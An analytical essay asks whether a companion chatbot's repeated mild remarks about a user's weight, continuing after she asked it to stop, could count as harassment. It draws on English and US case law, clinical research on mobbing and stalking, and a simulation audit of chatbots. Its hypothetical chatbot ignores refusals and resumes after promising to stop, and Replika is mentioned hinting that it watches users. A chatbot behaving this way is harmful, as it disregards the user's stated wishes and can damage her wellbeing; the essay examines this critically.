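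The Court of Appeal's decision in *Worthington & Anor v Metropolitan Housing Trust Ltd* (2018) supports the principle more strongly because it followed a full trial. A housing association had written to two tenants accusing them of using security cameras to invade their neighbours' privacy. Mr Worthington had never had any cameras, and the association knew that Ms Parkin had hers for her own safety. Over several months the association and its solicitors threatened them both with eviction or injunctions and falsely told Mr Worthington that a court case was already under way. The trial judge awarded the tenants £4,750 and £4,160.

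On appeal, the association argued that the judge should have examined whether each letter was harassing. The court disagreed, citing *Iqbal*, and held that the judge had to consider the correspondence as a whole and did not need to find every letter oppressive. He did have to identify the letters he was counting, because a defendant facing such a serious finding is entitled to know its basis. A claimant with three weeks of chat would likewise need to list the replies she relied on, rather than submit the whole history and call all of it oppressive.

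### How serious the whole series must be

A series of acts must also be serious enough for the law to treat it as harassment and not as annoyance. The leading statement comes from *Majrowski*, although the issue in that case was whether an employer could be liable for harassment by its staff. The House of Lords held that it could. Lord Nicholls wrote that everybody has to put up with irritation and some upset in dealing with other people. Conduct becomes harassment when it goes beyond the unattractive or unreasonable and becomes "oppressive and unacceptable". Since harassment is also a crime, even a civil claim requires conduct serious enough for a conviction.

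*Iqbal* and *Majrowski* are compatible if the series of acts must be grave as a whole but each act need not be. The Court of Appeal applied both cases this way in *Worthington*. A mild reply can therefore count as part of the series, but the series as a whole must still reach a criminal level of seriousness.

Judges assess the gravity of conduct partly by its context. Lord Justice Gage remarked in *Conn* that behaviour might be harassment in a hospital ward but not in a barrack room. In *Worthington*, it mattered that the claimants were social tenants, whom a threat of eviction was likely to make especially anxious, and that their landlord already knew the facts that made its accusations baseless. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be something the user had disclosed. If the woman had told her companion that she was recovering from an eating disorder, and this was stored in its memory, the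 remarks about her weight would look far more serious than if she had only said that the subject bored her.

Arguably, this still wouldn't be enough. The letters in *Worthington* threatened people with the loss of their homes, and those in *Iqbal* attacked a solicitor's professional reputation. Rix's silent caller makes no explicit threat, but most people would find the calls sinister. A companion chatbot that recommends salad has no power over the user and may not seem sinister. These cases establish that mild acts can count towards harassment, but not that a series of only mild acts will amount to it.

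### 547 polite telephone calls

*Roberts v Bank of Scotland* (2013) comes closest to filling that gap. Ms Roberts had gone slightly over her overdraft limit, and the bank telephoned her 547 times in just over a year. She did not want to talk to call-centre staff and repeatedly asked the bank to stop calling, but it told her the calls would continue. According to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal*, which quotes the judgment at length, many of the calls were intimidating even though the callers spoke politely.

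Ms Roberts, who represented herself, won £7,500. The bank appealed against both the finding and the amount and lost. The Court of Appeal held that the bank's conduct "easily crosses the threshold" and could have led to a prosecution.

The most useful part of the judgment for a chatbot user is how the judges treated her refusals. They accepted that the bank had good reason to telephone at first, because she owed it money and a call is a sensible way to raise a debt. But she was entitled to refuse to discuss it by telephone, and after a few calls with the same result it was obvious that more would achieve nothing. From then on the bank could write to her or go to court, but it had no justification for ringing her. Calls that had been reasonable became unreasonable because she had refused them, even if the wording stayed the same.

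The bank also argued that it had no other practical way to contact customers who were behind on payments. One judge replied that banks should then include the damages in their costs. Another thought even this was too generous and that the bank should change its system. A chatbot company that argued it was technically difficult to make a model stop when asked could expect a similar answer.

The bank called Ms Roberts about ten times a week, and the woman's chatbot makes about ten remarks a week. But the bank called for a year, and each call interrupted whatever Ms Roberts was doing. The bank was also a creditor with real power over her, and the trial judge found its conduct controlling as well as intimidating. The woman can close her app, though some products would keep sending messages. *Roberts* is strong authority that politeness is no defence and that ignoring refusals makes conduct much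 more serious, but it is weaker authority for a case with three weeks of remarks and no intimidation.

### Letters sent by a computer

Lisa Ferguson, a property investor, moved her gas supply from British Gas to another company in May 2006. That August British Gas sent her a bill, followed by a reminder and a threat to disconnect her. In October she paid what she took to be her closing bill, £158.23, and received a letter confirming that her account was paid in full. In November British Gas billed her another £253.31 for a period after she had left.

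This went on until at least late January 2007. British Gas threatened to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit-rating agencies. The last threat worried her most because of her business. She wrote many letters, telephoned, complained to the industry watchdog and wrote twice to the company's chairman. Usually nobody answered. Sometimes she received an apology and a promise to deal with the problem, and then more bills arrived.

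Ferguson sued British Gas for £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses. She said her main aim was to hold the company to account. British Gas asked the court to strike out the claim, but in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009) all three Court of Appeal judges refused.

British Gas first argued that its conduct was not serious enough to meet the test in *Majrowski*. Lord Justice Jacob accepted the test but thought it strongly arguable that the letters met it, given how persistent and serious the threats were. British Gas also argued that Ms Ferguson had known the threats were unjustified. The judge called this absurd, since victims of harassment nearly always know that the threats against them are unjustified.

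The company also argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer, not a person, had generated them. This is its most relevant argument for chatbots. Jacob answered that people had programmed the computer and entered the data, and that British Gas's system had "at the very least, allowed the impugned conduct to happen". He added that a real person had to read the letters, whatever had sent them. Knowing that they came from a computer would not have reassured her, because the same computer might carry out the threats and nothing she had done so far had stopped it.

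The first answer carries over to chatbots reasonably well, though not perfectly. British Gas's staff presumably approved the wording of its standard letters, whereas nobody at a chatbot company writes or approves individual replies. But Jacob's argument relied on the company running the system and the system letting this happen, not on anyone having chosen the words.

Only half of the second answer applies to chatbots. A remark about someone's weight can hurt even if she knows that software produced it. But the letters were frightening partly because British Gas could disconnect a gas supply or damage a credit record, and most chatbots have no comparable power over their users. A chatbot company might therefore have a slightly stronger argument that a reasonable person would take the messages less seriously because a computer produced them.

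Finally, British Gas argued that a large company could be liable only if the claimant identified either a senior person who had directed the conduct or an employee for whose acts the company had to answer. Ms Ferguson could identify neither, because she had no way of knowing what went on inside the company. Jacob rejected the argument, but stressed that his views were provisional because the lawyers had not covered all the relevant cases.

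On those provisional views, a company knows what its employees know, even if its senior managers have never heard of the customer. Once the letters raise an arguable case, the company has to explain what it knew. The claimant does not need to prove actual knowledge, because "ought to know" is enough. The court considers whether a reasonable person with all the letters and all the victim's responses would see harassment, whatever the company's private excuses. Jacob doubted that a company could escape liability by saying that one department didn't know what another was doing, and he noted that the Act has no defence of "accidental" harassment. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009), a housing lawyers' commentary, concludes that on this approach it would not matter what any individual at British Gas knew.

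This would be close to ideal for the woman with the chatbot. A reasonable person who read her request to stop and the chatbot's next thirty remarks might well think something had gone badly wrong. It wouldn't matter that no employee had ever opened the chat.

Lord Justice Lloyd agreed that the claim should go ahead but was more cautious. He thought that a court must decide whose conduct it is before it can work out what information to give the imaginary reasonable person. That order matters for a chatbot because a user's stop request may reach only the model and a database, whereas people at British Gas had answered some of Ms Ferguson's letters and calls. If a court treats the database as the company's information, Jacob's approach works. If it requires an employee to have seen the request, the user would be in a much better position after emailing the help centre. The judges in *Ferguson*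 did not have to settle this, and companies have other arguments about responsibility that go beyond harassment law.

Lord Justice Sedley, who was blunter than his colleagues, thought it would be remarkable if incorporation protected a company from liabilities that a natural person could not avoid. He also thought public authorities should bring such cases, so that individuals did not have to risk their savings and homes.

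In *Ferguson*, the court decided only that a claim of harassment by automated letters might succeed, although people often cite the case as a ruling that such letters are harassment. The court was considering whether to strike out the claim, so it had to assume that Ms Ferguson would prove everything she alleged. The case never went to trial because British Gas settled for an undisclosed sum, as OUT-LAW, a legal news service, reported. The decision is good evidence that an English court will not dismiss a harassment claim just because a computer sent the messages.

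A chatbot company could also argue that nothing about its chatbot's remarks was deliberate, because Lord Sumption described harassment in *Hayes* as a "persistent and deliberate course of unreasonable and oppressive conduct". This argument is probably weaker than it looks. Mr Willoughby had meant to send his letters, so the court had no reason to consider unintended conduct, and the Act covers people who merely ought to know that their conduct amounts to harassment. Five years later, in *Worthington*, the Court of Appeal upheld liability although the trial judge had found only hopeless carelessness, not malice or actual knowledge of harassment. Still, someone at the housing association had chosen to send the letters in that case. A judge who wanted to rule against the woman could say that at least the sending must be deliberate, and that no person sent her the chatbot's remarks. The best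 reply is that the company deliberately runs the chatbot, much as British Gas deliberately ran its billing system.

### American tests

The United States has no single law equivalent to the 1997 Act. Separate state and federal laws cover private disputes, crimes, workplaces and debt collection, and these laws differ considerably in how they treat intention.

| Law | What has to happen | Effect on the person | State of mind |
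|---|---|---|---|
| English 1997 Act | Conduct on at least two occasions | Alarm or distress, with gravity | Knew or ought to have known |
| California civil harassment statute | A series of acts showing continuity of purpose | Substantial emotional distress | Knowing and wilful conduct |
| California Penal Code, section 653m(b) | Repeated calls or electronic contact | None required | Intent to annoy or harass |
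| Federal workplace law (Title VII) | Severe or pervasive conduct | A working environment that is abusive | No intent to harass, but a link to sex, race or another protected trait |
| Federal debt-collection rule | More than seven calls in seven days about one debt | None required for the presumption | The number of calls raises a presumption |

California's civil harassment statute, section 527.6 of its Code of Civil Procedure, lets a person seek a restraining order. It covers violence, credible threats, and a knowing and wilful course of conduct that seriously alarms, annoys or harasses a specific person and has no legitimate purpose. The acts can take place over any period, however short, if they show "continuity of purpose". The statute lists examples, including harassing letters, calls and emails.

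Mild acts can add up to harassment under this statute, but only if together they would cause a reasonable person substantial emotional distress and actually caused the person targeted such distress. The judge also needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. In *Schild v. Rubin* (1991), a California appeal court overturned an order against neighbours whose basketball games had disturbed the people next door. The noise was repeated and unwelcome, but the court did not think it had caused severe enough distress. A company whose chatbot kept making polite remarks about lunch would compare them to the basketball noise in its defence.

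Lack of intent is a bigger problem here than in England. A language model has no purpose that continues from one reply to the next, so the woman would have to show that the company had one. She could point to a system prompt that told the chatbot to encourage weight loss, or to a decision not to change its behaviour after complaints. The company would answer that its purpose was legitimate because it meant to offer a helpful companion. Without evidence that someone at the company made such a choice, her case would probably fail. The statute also excludes constitutionally protected activity, so the company could try a free-speech argument. Even if she won, she would get an order against future remarks, not damages.

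The criminal law is harder still to apply. Section 653m(b) of California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to contact someone repeatedly by telephone or electronic device "with intent to annoy or harass". Mild messages can qualify because the offence depends on repetition and motive, and even a caller who says nothing can commit it. But a prosecutor has to prove the intent, and a chatbot's lack of it would defeat the case unless a human at the company had wanted to annoy the user. The section also exempts contact made in good faith or in the ordinary course of business, which would cover most of what a chatbot company does.

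*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows that constitutional law can require proof of a defendant's mental state even when the statute does not. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who never replied. She blocked him repeatedly, and he opened new accounts. Some messages were disturbing, but others were ordinary, such as one asking whether she wanted anything from the store. Colorado's stalking law required serious emotional distress, but the prosecution did not have to prove that he understood the effect of his messages. The US Supreme Court overturned the decision upholding his conviction. It held that when a prosecution depends on treating messages as threats, the state must prove that the defendant at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that they would seem threatening. The ruling is about threats, so it doesn't settle what the state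 must prove about a long series of mild messages that nobody would find threatening.

Repeated acts can add up to harassment much more easily under workplace law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, and courts treat harassment as discrimination when it is "severe or pervasive" enough to create an abusive working environment. Because of the "or", frequent conduct can qualify even if no single incident is severe.

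In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the president of an equipment-rental company repeatedly insulted a manager, Teresa Harris, for being a woman and made sexual innuendos. When she complained, he said he had been joking, apologised and promised to stop. A few weeks later he started again, and she resigned. The Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove psychological injury. Courts should look at all the circumstances, including how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or just an offensive remark, and whether it interfered with the employee's work. Both the employee and a reasonable person must find the environment abusive. The woman in the example experienced a similar pattern, as her chatbot also promised to stop and then started again.

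*National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002) came even closer to the reasoning in *Iqbal*. A Black employee of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, alleged years of racist jokes and insults, many of them too old for a separate complaint. The Supreme Court held that a hostile environment claim under American workplace law rests on the cumulative effect of many acts, and that a single act may not be unlawful by itself. If at least one act falls within the filing period, a court can consider the whole series, including the older acts.

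An employee does not have to prove that the harasser meant to harass, so a claim would not automatically fail because a chatbot has no malice. But the conduct must be connected to sex, race or another protected trait. Remarks about weight would qualify if, for example, women received them and men did not. The larger obstacle is that Title VII protects employees from discrimination by employers, and the woman doesn't work for the chatbot company. The cases help her mainly as a model for judging a long series of remarks. They might apply directly if an employer required its staff to use such a chatbot and ignored their complaints.

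Debt collection has the most mechanical test. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars collectors from telephoning people repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. For decades, courts had to decide how many calls were too many. Then, in November 2021, a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took effect that set limits. A collector who calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt is presumed to have broken the law, as is one who calls again within a week of speaking to the person about it.

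A collector who exceeds either limit is presumed to have broken the law, and one who stays within both is presumed to have complied, but evidence can overturn either presumption. Under the regulator's official commentary, that evidence includes the person's earlier statements, such as a request for no further contact. Six calls a week could therefore still be unlawful after a clear refusal. Ms Roberts's bank, at about ten calls a week, would have exceeded the limit, although the American law generally does not cover lenders collecting their own debts.

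Polite calls count towards the total just as rude ones do, and the presumption can arise even if the collector used an automatic dialler. The statute still refers to intent, but a claimant can begin with a call log and leave the collector to explain it. None of this applies directly to chatbots, and the rule's limits do not cover even a collector's texts or emails. Seven would also be an arbitrary number for remarks in a conversation the user started, since each remark interrupts less than a ringing telephone. But a legislature that wanted to regulate persistent chatbots could copy the method by setting a number of unwelcome replies after a stop request and requiring the company to justify any beyond it.

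## Clinical thresholds for repeated mistreatment

The English Act requires at least two occasions, which does little to help decide when a series of mild remarks has become serious. Clinicians and psychologists have proposed stricter numerical thresholds, mainly because they had to decide whom to study and whom to treat. Their evidence comes from work with employees, schoolchildren and victims of stalking. All of it concerns what people do to each other, so applying it to a chatbot requires some adjustment.

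### Mobbing at work

Heinz Leymann, a psychologist in Sweden, studied employees whose colleagues or managers had turned on them, and called this mobbing. *Mobbing and Psychological Terror at Workplaces* (Leymann, 1990) describes Leif, a Danish repairman in a Norwegian factory whose workmates kept making fun of his accent. One day he thumped the table and demanded that they stop. The jokes got worse, and workmates began sending him to machines that didn't need repairing. Managers concluded that Leif was the problem. He became ill, lost his job and could not find another.

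A single joke about a user's accent might pass as banter. Leymann observed that many of the acts involved in mobbing are fairly common in everyday life, but do damage because people use them systematically over a long period. Leymann's 1990 definition of mobbing required hostile communication almost every day for at least six months. *El Contenido y Desarrollo del Mobbing en el Trabajo* (Leymann, 1996), the Spanish version of a later paper, lowered the frequency to once a week and kept the six months. It also distinguished mobbing from ordinary conflict by how often and how long the acts go on, not by what they are.

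Of the clinical criteria, the weekly one is the most favourable to a complaint about mild acts, because the acts must be hostile but none has to be severe. In interviews with a representative sample of about 2,400 people from the Swedish workforce, 3.5% met this criterion.

Leymann meant the definition to capture the point at which mistreatment starts to make people ill. The survey estimates how many employees had passed that point, but showing that it lies at six months would require comparing people mistreated for slightly less than six months with people mistreated for slightly longer. The definition also includes the considerable suffering that the acts cause, so a finding that victims of mobbing suffer is partly true by definition.

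### Scoring bullying with a questionnaire

Later researchers mostly measured bullying with the revised Negative Acts Questionnaire. As *Workplace gender-based violence and associated factors among university women in Enugu* explains, the questionnaire lists 22 acts, such as exaggerated teasing or exclusion from the social group. Employees rate how often they experienced each one in the past six months, from 1 (never) to 5 (daily), so totals range from 22 to 110. Only three of the acts involve physical intimidation. Ståle Einarsen, Helge Hoel and Guy Notelaers tested the questionnaire on data from 5,288 UK employees, according to the Bergen Bullying Research Group's *NAQ validated in new paper*.

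Researchers need a cut-off to decide from a total score whether someone is a victim. They first identify victims by some other sign, known as a gold standard, and then try each possible score as the cut-off. A low cut-off catches nearly all the victims but also many people who aren't victims. Raising it reduces these false positives but misses more victims. The best compromise depends on the gold standard.

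Notelaers and Einarsen used this method to set a lower threshold of 33 and a higher one of 45. Petrović, Vukelić and Čizmić (2017), in *Rocking at 81 and Rolling at 34*, did the same with Serbian employees. Their gold standards combined people's own view of whether they were victims with their health, satisfaction with life and intention to leave the job. Their lower threshold was similar, at 34, but their higher one was 81. To score 81, an employee would need to suffer about fifteen of the 22 acts every day. León-Pérez, Sánchez-Iglesias and colleagues, in *Cutoff scores for workplace bullying*, acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to label someone a target.

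The way the questionnaire adds up matters a great deal for a chatbot that keeps returning to one subject. Suppose an employee's manager makes the same kind of remark every day for six months and does nothing else on the list:

21 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 26

The first employee's score is well below 33. A colleague who has experienced eleven different acts "occasionally" scores 11 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 33, which the Enugu study would class as bullied. Experiencing a wider variety of acts raises the total, and a threat counts no more than a joke. Under Leymann's criterion, the first employee easily qualifies, but the colleague might not if each act happened only once or twice.

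A shorter version, which lists nine acts, has the same feature. *Workplace Bullying and Violence on Burnout Among Bangladeshi Registered Nurses* gives the cut-offs as 15 for people at high risk and 23 for targets. One daily act and eight that never happen add up to 13, which is below both. An employee might tick several boxes for the same behaviour, for example by counting a remark as both teasing and criticism, so these totals are the lowest such a person would get.

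### Ten intrusions, four weeks or two

Early clinical definitions of stalking required only two unwanted acts or set no minimum. *Study of Stalkers* (Mullen and colleagues, 1999) used a much stricter minimum of ten unwelcome attempts to approach or communicate with the victim over at least four weeks. Attempts counted as unwelcome based on the victim's feelings, regardless of what the stalker claimed. The study examined 145 people whom courts, police, doctors and others had referred to a forensic psychiatry clinic in the Australian state of Victoria. These cases were serious, as half of the stalkers had persisted for a year or more and 52 had attacked the victim.

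In the second edition of *Stalkers and Their Victims*, Mullen, Pathé and Purcell explain that they deliberately set the numbers high so that nobody could doubt that the people in the study were stalkers. They did not intend the numbers as a test for victims. If a man has stood outside a woman's house nine nights in a row, they point out, it would be absurd to tell her to wait for a tenth. They think the right threshold depends on its purpose, and that the police may reasonably act on less than a researcher would require.

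The choice of threshold greatly affects how common stalking appears to be. Purcell, Pathé and Mullen (2002), in *The prevalence and nature of stalking in the Australian community*, posted a survey to 3,700 adults on Victoria's electoral roll and received 1,844 completed copies. Of the respondents, 23.4% had at some time experienced two or more unwanted intrusions that frightened them, and about 10% had experienced ten or more over at least four weeks.

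The team found that most episodes either ended within a day or two or continued for months, and two weeks was a convenient place to divide them. Strangers were responsible for 75% of the shorter episodes, according to a report of a lecture by Mullen in the newsletter of AAPL, the American forensic psychiatrists' association. In the longer episodes, the victim usually knew the stalker.

*Association between stalking victimisation and psychiatric morbidity in a random community sample* (Purcell, Pathé and Mullen, 2005) compared the mental health of the two groups with that of people matched for age, sex, education and employment who had never been harassed.

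| Measure | No harassment (432 people) | Up to two weeks (196) | More than two weeks (236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of the episode | – | 2 days | 6 months |
| Probable psychiatric case, from a questionnaire on general health | 19.3% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| Idea of suicide kept coming to mind in the past month | 2.6% | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| Marked trauma symptoms | Not measured | 5.1% | 16.3% |

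People whose harassment had ended within two weeks scored no worse than the comparison group on any measure of general health, within the study's margin of error, even though all of them had been frightened at least twice. Victims of longer stalking did worse on nearly everything, but they were also more likely to be separated or divorced. The researchers could not match the groups for this difference, and divorce could explain some of the distress.

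### Many mild acts or a few severe ones

None of the studies above compared people who had experienced equally mild acts at different frequencies, which would be the most useful comparison for mild replies. The questionnaire's total combines how often acts happened with how many kinds happened, so either could explain a link between a high total and poor health. In stalking, frequency and severity also tend to rise together. In a survey of 1,738 people about their own unwanted pursuit of a former or hoped-for partner, those who had repeated it most also reported more serious behaviour.

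The 2005 Australian study comes closest to separating the effects of severity and persistence, because it recorded threats separately. Among victims of longer stalking, 27.2% of those who had received explicit threats had marked trauma symptoms, compared with 9.0% of those who had not. The 9.0% is not far above the 5.1% for brief harassment. So for symptoms such as intrusive memories, severity seems to matter a lot, and persistence without threats may add fairly little.

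For general distress, by contrast, Purcell and colleagues found that neither threats nor assaults made a significant difference to whether a victim of longer stalking was a probable psychiatric case. Persistent stalking was apparently associated with anxiety and depression even without threats. If this carried over to chatbots, months of mild but unwelcome replies would be more likely to show up as low mood or poor sleep than as trauma.

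That assumption is doubtful, because a stalker who makes no threats may still follow someone home, which is very different from a chatbot recommending a salad. A sample of 236 may also be too small to reveal a moderate effect of threats. The researchers found no link between distress and the number of methods a stalker had used, but this is little evidence about frequency, since someone who receives five hundred telephone calls and nothing else has experienced only one method.

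Researchers disagree about whether harm begins at a threshold or increases gradually. Leymann argued for a threshold, writing that people "hardly ever suffer from degrees of mobbing". Belgian data make this doubtful. *A new technique to measure online bullying* cites a study that sorted Belgian employees into six groups by their exposure to negative acts. The groups ranged from employees who were not bullied (35%) to victims (3%), with limited criticism of their work (28%), limited negative encounters (17%), occasional bullying (9%) and work-related bullying (8%) in between. Notelaers, Van der Heijden and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring bullying at work with the short-negative acts questionnaire*, found four groups in 7,790 responses from 38 Belgian organisations.

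Even so, these results don't prove that distress rises smoothly with mistreatment. The statistical method looks for groups of people with similar answers, and it can find groups in data that have no natural divisions. Because it sorts people by what happened to them, distress could also still jump at some level of mistreatment. Conway et al. (2018) treat exposure on the short questionnaire as a continuous scale and add cut-offs that correspond to people's own perception of bullying. On that approach, a cut-off is a practical aid for deciding whom to help, and someone one point below it is probably not much better off than someone one point above.

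The two-week threshold for stalking has the same limitation. It marks a gap in how long episodes last, with a median of two days in the shorter group and six months in the longer one. Comparing groups this far apart cannot show whether distress jumps in the third week or builds slowly over the following months.

### Whether one severe act is enough

Dan Olweus, a Norwegian psychologist whose work shaped research on school bullying, defined bullying as behaviour in which the aggressor means to hurt or upset the victim, does so repeatedly, and has more power, so that the victim finds it hard to fight back. He accepted that a single serious incident could sometimes count as bullying, and emphasised repetition mainly to exclude occasional trivial acts.

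Many workplace researchers are less flexible. Matthiesen and Einarsen (2010), in *Bullying in the Workplace*, describe bullying as mainly a matter of persistence and long duration. They have a practical reason for this emphasis, because the Norwegian word for bullying became so popular that people used it even for good-natured joking. The stalking researchers also see the danger of a low threshold. Mullen and colleagues once assessed someone accused of stalking for walking past a person and looking at them three or four times in about an hour at a market. But they also ask why a woman should not be able to call it stalking when a man she doesn't know has followed her home on two nights.

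The health data don't settle whether to require persistence. Among people who had experienced brief harassment in the 2005 study, those who had received threats or suffered an assault were no more likely than the others to have high distress scores. This could support requiring persistence, but the survey measured distress in the past week or month, often long after the event, so it would have missed anyone who had suffered badly and recovered. It also left out people with only one incident.

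Much of the dispute is about which word to use. One severe act can injure someone, and a clinician would treat the injury whether or not the act counts as bullying. Olweus's exception for single severe acts does not cover the woman who received thirty polite remarks, because her complaint depends entirely on repetition.

### Counting a chatbot's replies

Frequency is the easiest condition to apply to a chatbot, and the evidence is better than in most human cases. Employees have to remember how often something happened over six months, whereas a chat history has dates. The thresholds give quite different results for thirty remarks in three weeks:

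| Threshold | Result for the woman's chat history |
|---|---|
| Leymann: weekly for six months | Frequent enough, but more than five months too short |
| Negative Acts Questionnaire: total of 33 | 26 at most, if the remarks count as one kind of act |
| Mullen and colleagues: ten intrusions over four weeks | Enough remarks, but a week too short |
| Purcell and colleagues: two frightening intrusions, continuing past two weeks | Long enough, but only if the remarks frightened her |

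What counts as one occasion is less obvious. A chatbot can produce ten unwelcome replies in ten minutes, which would satisfy a rule requiring ten intrusions but looks more like one bad conversation. It seems sensible to count the days with an unwelcome reply as well as the replies. Thirty remarks over eighteen evenings are much closer to what these researchers studied than thirty in one sitting.

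The stalking thresholds are also hard to apply to chatbots because they count intrusions, which the stalker initiates. A chatbot mostly replies when the user writes to it, so only its unprompted messages clearly count as intrusions.

Remarks about weight are also unlikely to frighten the woman, and would more probably make her ashamed or irritated. Mullen and colleagues describe a milder pattern in which an overeager suitor keeps intruding on someone who has not clearly refused. The person is usually irritated, and a firmer refusal may end the intrusions. A companion chatbot that keeps flirting looks rather like this, except that a firm refusal may have no lasting effect. But a companion that hints it is watching the user, as in some of the Replika screenshots, could cause fear.

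### Whether the harasser has to mean it

Intent is much harder to apply to a chatbot. Olweus required it, and Leymann believed that all the acts in a mobbing case shared a wish to get at the victim or punish them. If intent is essential, a chatbot cannot mob anyone, because it has no grudge to act on. Someone at the company might want to upset users, but that seems unlikely because it would be bad for business.

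Some stalking researchers define stalking by the reaction of the person who receives it, provided that a reasonable person would understand the fear. They describe Patrick, who telephoned his estranged wife repeatedly, followed her, watched her house at night, made threats and tore up a fence. She barricaded herself in her home and needed sleeping tablets. Patrick sincerely believed he was being a good husband and saving his marriage, but she was still a victim.

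The questionnaire doesn't depend on motive either, since employees report what happened to them and how often. In the 2005 study, distress was about the same whether the stalker was a former partner, a colleague or a stranger. Those groups presumably had different motives, though the researchers did not measure motive.

It therefore seems reasonable to drop the requirement of intent when the aim is to recognise and treat harm. But all of this research concerns harassers whom the victim could suspect of meaning it, and an insult hurts partly because the victim thinks somebody wanted to hurt them. The same number of remarks may be less distressing to a user who knows that the chatbot means nothing by them, though that may not comfort a user who thinks of it as a partner.

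### Closing the app

Power matters in these definitions because a victim with less power cannot end the mistreatment. Among adults at work, the harasser need not be the boss. Leymann describes Eva, a prison canteen manager whose own cooks turned against her. She became helpless once senior managers took their side. In mobbing, the two sides may start as equals, and the imbalance is clear when one can no longer stop the mistreatment without outside help.

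A chatbot has no rank and cannot fire anyone. The user can close the app, delete the account or switch to a competitor, usually within a minute. This is a strong reason to say that the clinical conditions are not met for someone who tried a companion chatbot last week and dislikes its jokes, however many it made.

People asked why victims of mobbing don't simply resign. Leymann answered that finding another job becomes harder with age, and noted that the people who developed post-traumatic stress disorder from mobbing were rarely under 40. They could have resigned, but they would have lost too much. The equivalent question for a chatbot user is what she would lose by leaving.

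A user who leaves a companion chatbot might lose a great deal. It may hold months of shared history that she can't take elsewhere, and it may be the only one she talks to about her problems. Sewell Setzer wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without his chatbot, which suggests that closing the app is not a realistic option for some users. Strong attachment can thus create the kind of dependence the clinicians had in mind, even though the chatbot has no authority. The user is also worse off because she can't negotiate. The chatbot may not keep following her requests to stop, and only the company can change how the product works.

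A clinician can't assume from the type of product that a user is attached to it, and would have to ask. Useful signs include whether the user has tried to leave and then come back, whether she has other people to confide in, and whether she stays for something other than the unwelcome replies. Daily use alone is weak evidence, since people also use products daily because they like them.

General-purpose assistants will usually be easier to leave, because another one can do the same work. The main exception is an assistant that an employer requires its staff to use. An employee who finds its comments humiliating can't stop using it without risking her job, so her position is close to that of the workers Leymann studied.

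## Showing that repeated replies caused distress

Thirty unwelcome remarks can meet a legal or clinical requirement for repetition without having hurt anyone. Suppose the woman says that three weeks of comments about her weight have left her anxious and unable to eat in front of other people. The company might answer that she was anxious before she installed the app, that she had a bad month at work, or that a single remark about a photo caused all the harm. To rebut these arguments, she needs to show that she was distressed, that the replies contributed to her distress, and that the series caused more distress than its worst message would have caused alone.

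If one of the thirty replies did all the harm, the user's complaint is about that reply, and the other twenty-nine hardly matter. Even where the law does not require actual distress, anyone who claims damages for anxiety has to prove the anxiety.

### What one person's history can show

The best evidence of distress is a record made at the time, such as a diary, a doctor's notes or a message to a friend, rather than the user's memory months later. The chat itself may also help, for example if the user told the chatbot that a remark had made her cry.

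It is harder to show that the replies contributed to her distress. She could compare her mood after the eighteen evenings with remarks to her mood after the three without, but three evenings are too few to conclude much. Her low mood could also have led to the remarks. On a bad day she may talk more about food, which gives the chatbot more openings to mention her weight, so low moods and remarks would coincide even if the remarks had no effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem with isolation. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both.

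The timing of a user's distress can suggest whether one message or the whole series caused it. If she was fine until a remark about a photo and miserable from that evening on, that remark is probably the cause. If her mood sank a little each week while the remarks stayed much the same, the series seems more likely. But a bad month at work could also produce either pattern.

One user's history can't show how the same three weeks would have gone for her if the chatbot had stopped when she asked. Researchers get around this by comparing groups of people, ideally formed at random so that the only systematic difference between them is what the chatbot did.

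| Kind of evidence | Was there distress? | Did the replies contribute? | Did the series do more than its worst message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's complaint | Yes, by the user's own account | Only the user's opinion | Only the user's opinion |
| Chat history with daily mood ratings | Yes | Suggestive, but bad moods may prompt the replies | Suggestive at best |
| Conversations with simulated users | No | No, but they can show what makes a chatbot's replies worse | No |
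| Experiment with one message | Yes, for immediate feelings | Yes | No |
| Experiment with weeks of use | Yes | Yes, for whatever the researchers varied | Only if they varied the number of replies and kept the worst one the same |

### Risk scores that rise with each turn

Simulation is the easiest way to study long conversations without upsetting anyone. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method they called SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays a person with a mental-health vulnerability and talks to the chatbot under test. The method combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things the person might want, such as reassurance or a close bond with the chatbot, to make 30 user profiles. The language model played each profile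 in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, all released in 2025 or earlier.

Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). On average, the scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. The researchers then sorted the conversations by the shape of their scores and found four types:

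- Low risk, with almost no rise.
- Gradual escalation over many turns.
- Early escalation, where concerning replies appeared after the first turn and continued.
- Recovery, where the risk rose and then fell.

These types are a convenient description and probably don't reflect a natural division. The researchers chose the number of groups using a measure on which 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Four groups scored 0.323 and three scored 0.305.

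To check the scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at r = 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ratings from two doctors who saw the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The model therefore predicted a doctor's rating about as well as another doctor would. The low correlation between doctors also means that they often disagree about which replies are worrying, so an expert witness may not settle the matter.

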